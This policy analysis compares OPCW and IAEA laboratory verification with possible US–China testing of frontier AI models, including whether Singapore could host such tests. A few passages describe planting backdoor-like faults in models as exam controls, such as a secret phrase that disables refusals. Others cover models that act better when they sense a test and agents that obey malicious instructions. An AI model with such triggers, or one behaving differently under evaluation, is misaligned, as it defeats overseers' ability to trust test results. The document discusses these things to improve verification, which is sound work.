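The OPCW (2026) ran its 58th test from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the results. The samples were spiked with seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down in water. Twenty-five laboratories received grades for their analysis.

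| Grade | What the laboratory did | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all seven chemicals with enough supporting data | 12 |
| B | Identified six with enough data | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 2 |

Hungary's military laboratory identified all seven chemicals in an OPCW test but got a D because its data were not good enough to support any of them. The OPCW wants evidence that another chemist can check, and gives no credit for a correct answer without it. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test.

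To be designated, a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its three latest grades must be three As, or two As and a B, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It must then normally take a test every calendar year, although the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) allow its work on real samples to count towards keeping its status.

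After a poor result, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation, and either way it stops sending the laboratory real samples. In March 2026 it had designated 29 laboratories in 24 countries and temporarily suspended four of them. The four were apparently in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, one in each, and were the only laboratories with a C or D among their last three grades. Seven years earlier, when it had designated only 22 laboratories, it had also suspended four (OPCW, 2019). Suspension is therefore routine, which makes designation more credible.

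The OPCW designates laboratories separately for biomedical samples such as blood, which require more sensitive instruments. A laboratory needs two As, or an A and a B, in its last two biomedical tests. A single C or two Bs in a row is enough for suspension. By August 2024, 18 laboratories in 14 countries had qualified, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024).

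### Following the Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

The full OPCW team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. It collected samples at sites of possible contamination and took blood from the three patients after checking their identities against official photographs. The team used only its own equipment. Britain argued in a statement to the OPCW that this meant nobody could blame British instruments for contaminating the evidence. The team sealed the samples, took them to the OPCW laboratory and kept a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample and when.

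Staff there split the samples in front of a British expert, and Britain kept one part of each. A government that disputes a result can therefore test its own part. The team also asked for parts of the samples British officials had taken earlier, to check the British analysis, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018).

When the OPCW sends out a sample for analysis, it also checks the laboratories' work. *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), written by the head of Türkiye's designated laboratory, describes the usual procedure. The OPCW gives the sample a new code and sends it to two laboratories, along with a control that contains a known chemical and a blank that should contain nothing relevant. Each laboratory also runs clean material through its own process to check for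 contamination. If a laboratory misses the known chemical or finds something in the blank, the OPCW has reason to doubt its other results.

Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples from Salisbury, and two others analysed the blood. The OPCW did not tell its member states which laboratories it had chosen, according to its *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). All four found the nerve agent. On 12 April the OPCW reported that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and that it was very pure. It named the chemical only in a classified report to member states, and it did not say who had used it.

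Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, announced that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical that he linked to American and British arsenals. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that a precursor of BZ was in the control sample that his staff had prepared to check the laboratories' work. Both laboratories had reported it, as they should have, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018).

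The Spiez laboratory could not defend itself because its contract with the OPCW requires confidentiality. Its spokesman said it could neither confirm nor deny Lavrov's claim, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The OPCW also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to hide their identities. This protects scientists from political pressure, but governments have to trust the OPCW's account of what the laboratories found.

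### Who draws the conclusion

The laboratories do not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017, the OPCW's fact-finding mission could not safely visit the site. It attended autopsies in a neighbouring country, collected specimens from casualties and interviewed witnesses. It ranked each piece of evidence as primary, secondary or tertiary, partly according to how many people had handled it (OPCW, 2017).

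The mission had full custody of the biomedical specimens and considered them "incontrovertible" evidence that people had been exposed to sarin or something like it. It had less control over the environmental samples because other people had collected them. Some came from the Syrian government, whose own laboratory tested one part while a designated laboratory tested another. Their results were broadly the same, according to Al-Bab (2017).

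The mission then combined the laboratory results with the witnesses' accounts and concluded that someone had used sarin as a weapon. Its mandate did not let it say who. A separate investigation by the OPCW and the UN had that job, and it blamed the Syrian government later that year.

### Swipes for nuclear inspectors

IAEA inspectors look for signs of nuclear activity by wiping equipment, floors or walls inside a plant with small cotton cloths, which they seal in bags. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, screens the cloths and sends them, identified by codes, to members of its Network of Analytical Laboratories. These laboratories measure uranium and plutonium, sometimes in single particles of dust.

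Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, an isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5% and a laboratory finds a particle enriched to 60%, the IAEA will ask the government to explain.

A suspicious laboratory result may have an innocent explanation. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. The IAEA later compared them with particles on parts from Pakistan and found that the results largely supported Iran's account. The laboratories had measured the particles correctly, but the agency needed information from another country to explain them.

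| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 laboratories for environmental samples, many of them military | About two dozen laboratories, many of them in nuclear research centres, besides the agency's own |
| Secrecy | Publishes members and grades, but not who analysed which samples | Hides a sample's origin from the laboratory and keeps most results confidential |
| Conclusion | OPCW staff or a fact-finding mission | IAEA staff, who report to its board |

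Neither network depends on its members being neutral. The OPCW has designated two laboratories each in China, Russia and the United States, and others in Iran, India and Pakistan. It can use laboratories in rival countries because it codes the samples, includes control samples, and never relies on one laboratory alone.

### Singapore's laboratory

Singapore's OPCW-designated laboratory belongs to DSO National Laboratories, the country's defence research organisation, which runs a high-containment facility for dangerous chemical and biological samples. By 2017 the laboratory was one of 19 designated facilities worldwide and the only one in South-east Asia, according to Mynewsdesk.

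In March 2026, DSO was still the only environmental laboratory in the region on the OPCW's list. It received an A in each of its last three environmental tests, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and identified all seven chemicals in the 2025 test. The two Malaysian laboratories in that test received a C and a D. DSO also held biomedical designation in 2024, after receiving an A in each of the two latest biomedical tests. One of its senior chemists, Chua Hoe Chee, has served as a scientific adviser to the OPCW, according to Tham's *Agent for Chemical Defence*.

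Outsiders can't tell from these grades how much real work, if any, DSO has done for the OPCW, because the OPCW keeps its choice of laboratories secret. Mynewsdesk reported that DSO was also developing tests for radiological and nuclear samples. This is a useful skill, but it doesn't make DSO a member of the IAEA's network, and DSO's established international role is in chemistry.

Singapore's record in chemical analysis is better evidence that it is suited to treaty work than its signatures on arms-control treaties, because an outside body has repeatedly tested its scientists and published the grades. But that record doesn't qualify DSO to evaluate AI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute could learn from DSO how to handle sensitive material, document every step and keep cases confidential.

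### A version for AI

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release any model that could carry out a long cyberattack on its own. A new inspectorate would test their declared models, using national AI institutes as its laboratories.

| Step | Chemical inspection | AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify the testers | Accreditation and exams with spiked samples | Accreditation and exams with models that contain planted faults |
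| Take the sample | Inspectors collect and seal it | Inspectors record the model's digital fingerprint and seal it inside protected hardware |
| Split the sample | The inspected state keeps a part | The developer keeps an identical copy |
| Add controls | A known chemical and a blank | A copy with a planted fault and a copy without one |
| Analyse | At least two laboratories | Two institutes run the same test |
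| Conclude | The OPCW compares the results with other evidence | The inspectorate compares the results with the agreement |

In the exam, the inspectorate could take an openly available model and train seven faults into it. One might be a secret phrase that switches off its refusals. Another might be an ability to break into one kind of server, which the model shows only when the user asks in a certain way. The institutes would have 15 days to find the faults. Like the Hungarian laboratory, an institute would get no credit for reporting a fault without records that let others reproduce it. Singapore could try the same exam in its scheme for accrediting commercial testers before anyone set up an inspectorate.

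A disputed test would be easier to repeat on a model than on a chemical sample, because chemists use up part of a sample when they analyse it and some nerve agents decay within days. Every copy of a model is identical, so a third institute could repeat the test a year later. Inspectors could also use the fingerprint to check that the developer had not altered the sealed copy.

Controls are harder to disguise in AI testing than in chemical analysis. A chemist sees three coded vials, but an experienced evaluator would soon recognise the writing style of Claude or DeepSeek and know which model was being inspected. The inspectorate would have to make the controls from the inspected model itself, with the developer's permission, by retraining one copy to have the fault and another to lack it. The planted fault should be a harmless stand-in, such as knowledge of an imaginary weapon, so that the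 inspectorate does not build what the agreement was meant to prevent.

A model that reached inspectors by some other route would be weaker evidence. If a whistleblower gave them a model file, two institutes could determine what the model can do, but not who trained it or whether anyone had changed it since. The inspectorate would need other evidence, much as the Khan Shaykhun mission did.

The institutes would report facts, for example that the model finished the simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, and the inspectorate would decide whether that broke the agreement. This would protect an institute in a small country, since it would never have to accuse the United States or China of a breach. Keeping the choice of institutes secret would protect it less. The OPCW can choose any two of 25 active environmental laboratories, which gives 300 possible pairs. If only four AI institutes could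 run the test, there would be six pairs, and journalists would probably guess the right one.

### When two evaluators make the same mistake

Suppose two laboratories each have a 5% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there and a 5% chance of missing one that is. If their errors are independent, both err together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. How much this helps depends on what the inspectorate does when they disagree.

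| Rule | Chance of accusing an innocent developer | Chance of missing a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if both report a fault | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Act if either reports a fault | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| If they disagree, a third institute decides | 0.73% | 0.73% |

The third rule is the best compromise, but all these figures are correct only if the institutes make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Suppose that a shared weakness misleads both institutes in 2% of cases, and that their other errors are independent. Each still errs in 5% of cases, but both now err in about 2.1%, more than eight times as often as before. Adding a third institute with the same weakness would not prevent these shared errors.

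AI evaluators share many weaknesses because they often use the same public benchmarks and software. They may also use the same AI model to grade answers. In the joint exercise that Singapore's institute helped lead, the AI judges were usually too lenient, so two institutes that relied on the same judge could both pass a model that human graders would have failed.

Both institutes could also agree on a wrong answer because the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better. Agreement between laboratories is strong evidence in chemistry partly because a sample of sarin does not change when a chemist examines it.

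The inspectorate could reduce these problems by having each institute run the common test and then a second test of its own design, with its own questions and human graders. If the two institutes' results on the common test agreed but one of the second tests found a fault, the inspectorate would know what to investigate. This would cost more, and the results of the second tests would be hard to compare because even small changes in method can alter an AI test's outcome.

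### Where the analogy fails

Chemists can check a laboratory's results against agreed reference values, because whoever prepares a test sample knows exactly what they added, and a chemical such as thiodiglycol is the same substance everywhere. AI testers have no equivalent reference for a frontier model's abilities, since nobody knows their true extent, including the developer. Engineers could plant faults in a model to test whether an institute finds them, but the results might not show how well it finds faults that emerge during ordinary training, which may be easier or harder to detect.

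AI results also depend more on the tester. Skill matters in chemistry too, since not all 25 laboratories got an A. But a chemist who finds nothing can say that any agent in the sample was below a certain concentration. An AI evaluator who finds nothing can only say that particular people, using particular methods for a certain time, did not get the model to do what they were testing for, and someone with a better prompt might still succeed.

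A treaty could partly deal with this by fixing the effort, for example by requiring 500 hours of work by testers who had passed the latest exam. The results would be comparable across models, but they would not measure what a model could do for a more determined attacker.

Theft is a much greater danger in AI testing than in chemistry. A laboratory that kept some of the Salisbury sample would have a tiny quantity of poison, whereas an institute that kept a copy of a frontier model would have the whole product, worth billions of dollars. The institutes would therefore have to send their tests to the model instead of receiving the model. Even if the protected hardware that Scher and Thiergart propose became secure enough for this, it would run only code that both sides had approved, and a developer that inspects the test code may learn what the test is meant to detect.

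Methods for testing AI also go out of date much faster than methods for testing chemicals. Mustard gas has not changed in a century, so a method that detects it remains useful for decades. The chemical network has had to adapt occasionally, as when Üzümcü proposed adding the Salisbury nerve agent to the OPCW's shared analytical database. An AI exam built around last year's models might not show whether an institute can test current ones.

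The OPCW's work on biological toxins suggests that a new exam can take years to develop. It ran seven exercises and a trial test between 2016 and 2024, and its second trial, on the poison ricin, was still only a step towards an official test (OPCW, 2026). An AI inspectorate might need new exams every few months. It could rarely reuse a planted model, because participants would learn the answers when they discussed the results, as the chemists do after each round.

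## Would China and the United States trust tests run in Singapore?

Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept the findings of a Singaporean laboratory working alone. Singapore is closer to the United States on defence and advanced technology but depends heavily on trade with China, so each government could suspect it of favouring the other. Both might still send their own testers to Singapore, which would require much less trust in the host.

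### Ties with the United States

American forces use air and naval bases in Singapore under a 1990 memorandum. In 2019 the two governments renewed it until 2035. American warships and patrol aircraft operate from Singapore in rotation, and Singapore has ordered F-35 fighters, which Washington sells only to countries it trusts to protect the technology. But Singapore is not a treaty ally, and neither country has promised to defend the other.

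Less than a month after that renewal, Singapore signed an expanded defence agreement with China. It provides for joint exercises and military exchanges but gives Chinese forces far less access to bases than American forces have. The difference matters because a model that is good at finding software flaws has military value, and Chinese officials would be sending it to a country that hosts the American navy.

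Singapore is also a founding signatory of Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. Many people see the group as an attempt to reduce dependence on China, so membership makes Singapore look less neutral on AI in particular, even though members do not test models for one another.

Singapore's most direct conflict of interest is financial. GIC, the sovereign wealth fund that manages much of Singapore's reserves, and the American investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, which valued the company at US$380 billion. If GIC's stake were worth US$2 billion and a bad safety result cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Singapore's reserves would lose US$200 million, almost 30 times what its AI Safety Institute receives in an average year.

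GIC makes its own investment decisions, and nothing suggests that it has tried to influence a test. But a Chinese developer whose model did worse than Claude could reasonably ask whether GIC's stake in Anthropic had affected the result, and so could OpenAI. Singapore could disclose the stake and leave Anthropic's models to another country's testers, but Anthropic's competitors could still complain that Singapore had been too harsh on them.

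### Ties with China

Trade with China is worth far more to Singapore than any single investment in AI. Goods trade between the two countries came to S$162.9 billion in 2025, or 11.7% of Singapore's total, according to The Business Times' *Singapore, China launch FTA upgrade talks as leaders discuss closer AI ties*. Singapore has been China's largest source of foreign direct investment, by annual flows, since 2013. In November 2026 the two governments began negotiating an upgrade to their free trade agreement that would cover the digital economy.

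Some of the technology ties are close to the testers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, opened a joint AI research institute in 2018 with Nanyang Technological University, the home of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In November 2025 the national programme behind the SEA-LION model released a version built on Qwen. Chinese researchers also contributed to both versions of the Singapore Consensus.

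Other Chinese AI companies have moved to Singapore partly to look less Chinese, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". The start-up Manus moved its headquarters there in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for US$2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*. Moving to Singapore evidently did not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach, and American officials could conclude the same about other Chinese-founded companies there.

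China has also shown that it can put pressure on Singapore. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan and held them for two months. A testing body would need to be ready for similar pressure after a bad result for a Chinese model.

### The invitation from Shanghai

China now has its own AI group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan and five members of ASEAN. WAICO is supposed to coordinate governance rules and technical standards and help developing countries build their AI industries, so its members may have some influence on how China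 thinks AI should be tested.

Singapore has been invited to join WAICO. Josephine Teo told parliament on 9 September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider engagement with China and other AI initiatives, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. She did not want to compare WAICO one to one with Pax Silica, and said the overall relationship with each partner was what mattered. Singapore had announced no decision by late November, although Prime Minister Wong met China's president, premier and a vice-premier on three consecutive days that month.

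Reuters reported in August that the United States was preparing to warn a dozen countries that it would exclude them from Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese framework. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had offered ASEAN countries "exclusive privileges" for their support.

Kazakhstan is a useful test of the American warning. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington about three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that in October it was still the only country in both groups. So the United States had not carried out the reported threat in the only case where it could. But Singapore has more to lose than Kazakhstan, because its data centres and chip trade depend on American technology.

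Scholars in Singapore see some benefits in joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks membership would give the country more say over AI standards if WAICO turns out to be substantive and independent, according to the Taiwanese report *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (SUN Media, 2026). Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argued that membership could give Singapore technology it cannot develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States.

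Membership of both groups would make Singapore look more balanced without making its tests more reliable. A sceptical government would care more about whether its own scientists could repeat the tests.

### How China talks about Singapore

Chinese leaders speak warmly about Singapore, mostly when discussing trade and development. On 20 November, Xi Jinping described the two countries as friendly neighbours and key development partners. The next day, Premier Li Qiang said China wanted to strengthen political trust, cooperate more on AI and support each other's "core interests", according to 聯合新聞網's *星國接任明年東協輪值主席國 黃循財會李強*. Beijing uses that phrase for matters it will not compromise on, above all Taiwan. The phrase is normal diplomatic language, but it shows that the friendship has limits. If Singapore published a finding that a Chinese model was dangerous, Beijing might take it as an attack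 on its interests, however good the test was.

Wong and Li also discussed international coordination on AI safety and welcomed the completed mapping between the AI governance frameworks of IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry institute whose staff contributed to the Consensus. The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* reports that the mapping could save companies from duplicating compliance work in the two markets. Singapore is therefore one of the few countries with mappings to both American and Chinese institutions' frameworks. But the Chinese mapping, like the American ones, doesn't commit either government to accept the other's test results.

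None of the leaders publicly offered to let Singapore test a Chinese model. Chinese scholars who discuss AI safety have concentrated on direct talks with Washington. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University praised the idea of an incident alert system because it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". The two governments would need to exchange telephone numbers and agree on definitions, but they could run such a system without a laboratory in a third country.

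### China's own testers

China would probably prefer its own evaluators, and it has several. Companies that want to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must assess its safety and register it with the authorities. The technical standard for these assessments calls for a manual check of at least 1,000 of the model's answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The standard forbids material that undermines state power, among other things, and Chinese officials would not want a foreign laboratory to decide what counts as such material.

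The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in early 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, links universities and laboratories including Tsinghua. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done the work that most resembles frontier testing in Britain. In July 2025 it published an assessment of American and Chinese models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
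- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory set two thresholds in each area, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. Much more capable models have appeared since then, so the results are dated, but they show that a Chinese institution already tests for dangers that Singapore's institute does not.

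The Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops its own models, so it has a conflict of interest at least as serious as the one created by Singapore's stake in Anthropic. It could only test American closed models as ordinary customers see them, with their safeguards on.

American officials likewise test Chinese models without asking. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the Center could download the models and run them on its own computers.

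China and the United States therefore don't need Singapore to examine each other's openly released models. A testing site there would be useful mainly for closed and unreleased models, the ones both sides least want to share.

### Would Washington send its models?

Developers and officials in the United States have several reasons to refuse tests run in Singapore, and the best one is the fear of theft. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. China called the accusation groundless. A tester asks a model thousands of difficult questions and keeps the answers, and a company would want those records for distillation. An American developer would notice that one of the accused firms had a joint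 laboratory at the university that houses Singapore's institute.

Anthropic already distrusts Chinese-owned companies in third countries. In September 2025 it barred any company more than half owned by Chinese entities from using its models, wherever the company is based. The rule does not affect Singapore's government.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, because Chinese firms had been able to use such chips through data centres abroad. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A testing site could use this exemption by testing models on an American company's computers in Singapore, but Chinese developers would be unlikely to want to load an unreleased model onto them.

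Days later, the US Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing firm, and six related companies because they might have diverted chips. Singapore's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025. American intelligence agencies suspect one of its former executives of having worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Singapore's police concluded that she had played down her role in the firm, and they barred her from returning, but they found too little evidence to charge her over the server purchases. The authorities did not investigate her for espionage.

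The case doesn't show that Singapore protects Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Wong said the government was working on a mechanism that would let America do its own enforcement, and complained that Washington had not supplied all the information Singapore asked for. He also said Singapore could monitor chips used locally and help American officials check them, but could not follow chips that companies recorded as sales in Singapore and then sent elsewhere, many of which never enter the country.

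Singapore could protect models better than it can protect chips, because a model could stay in one guarded building. The F-35 sale suggests that Washington will trust Singapore with very sensitive technology if the security is good enough. That would probably require a defence-style facility, staff with security clearances and no Chinese partners nearby. But the more the site satisfied the Pentagon, the more a Chinese developer would suspect that American intelligence had access to it. The planned chip inspections add to this problem, because Singapore would be helping American officials check how Chinese firms use data centres while asking other Chinese firms to trust its computers.

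### Where the official talks stand

The two governments discussed an AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it then. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, who leads on China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

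Trump and Xi confirmed both ideas in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces the two sides' statements, which are nearly identical except that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House therefore announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November.

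Bessent gave the clearest hint about testing when he said, before the November summit in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Exchanging methods would be useful, but it is a much smaller step than letting the other side run a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in the same article that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

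The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and produced no announced breakthrough on AI. The incident system remained an agreement in principle, and its scope was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its account, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Press accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue.

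Trump also told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. This suggests he is more likely to make a deal with Xi than to join an international inspectorate. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, partly because China can't tell which part of a divided American government to deal with.

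### Four ways to share the testing

If the talks led to an agreement requiring tests of declared frontier models, Singapore could play a different part in each of four arrangements. The judgements about the two governments in this table are inferences from their behaviour, because neither has commented on any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Would the US accept it? | Would China accept it? | Singapore's part |
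|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore tests the models alone | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Runs the tests and reports the results |
| American and Chinese laboratories test the same models side by side in Singapore | Possible, for a few models | Possible, if it has equal rights | Provides and guards the site |
| A mixed team tests them for an international body | Unlikely under Trump | More likely, if China helps design the body | Hosts the team and supplies some of its members |
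| Each country tests its own models by a shared method | Most likely | Most likely | Helps write the method and runs practice exercises |

If Singapore did the testing alone, neither superpower would have to let the other's staff near its models. One team would also use one method, so nobody would need to reconcile two sets of results. But both powers would have to rely on the honesty, skill and courage of a small country. Its institute has not yet tested for dangerous capabilities on its own, its reserves are partly invested in Anthropic, and both powers can hurt its economy. The losing side could easily dismiss even a fair result.

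Side-by-side testing would solve much of this problem, because each government would believe its own scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. Soviet scientists therefore measured an American test in Nevada with their own instruments, and Americans measured a Soviet one in what is now Kazakhstan. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on how to verify it.

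AI would be harder. Testing a model closely may show a rival how to get more out of its own models, whereas measuring an explosion does not teach a scientist to build the bomb. The two teams could also argue about chance differences. If the American team saw a model complete a simulated attack in seven of ten attempts and the Chinese team saw two of ten, the gap would look like bad faith. Yet two teams with identical methods would get a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. If each team made 40 attempts and saw the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The governments would need to fix the number of attempts in advance and agree on who keeps a copy of the records, as chemical inspectors do when they split a sample.

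The first exercise could use models that anyone can download, one American and one Chinese. Neither side would reveal a secret, and both would learn whether their teams can get the same results.

A mixed team working for an international body would give other countries a stake in the results. Because the body would issue the findings, they would not look like American accusations against China, or the reverse. China has generally preferred bodies that many states negotiate, and it stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative partly because Washington had created it. But Trump's remarks in Shenzhen weigh against such a body, and building one would take years.

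Staffing would be another weakness. The IAEA lets states reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its approval from several of the most experienced ones. A government that feared an AI test could likewise reject the evaluators best at finding dangerous capabilities.

Under the last arrangement, each country would test its own models and share the results. No model would leave its home country, and the arrangement fits Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices. It could also begin before the two sides trusted each other, which is what Sun valued in the alert system.

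The weakness of this arrangement is that each government would be testing its own country's models. It could test a weaker version of a model, or stop testing when the results became embarrassing. Repeating the tests on released models would catch some of this, but Chinese models would be easier to check. American scientists can download many of them and run the agreed tests themselves, whereas Chinese scientists can use the best American models only through the developers' own services, with the safeguards on. China could fairly object that it was giving more evidence than it received. The United States could reduce the imbalance by letting Chinese testers query a closed model with its safeguards off, under American supervision, but that would require much of the trust that the arrangement was meant to make unnecessary.
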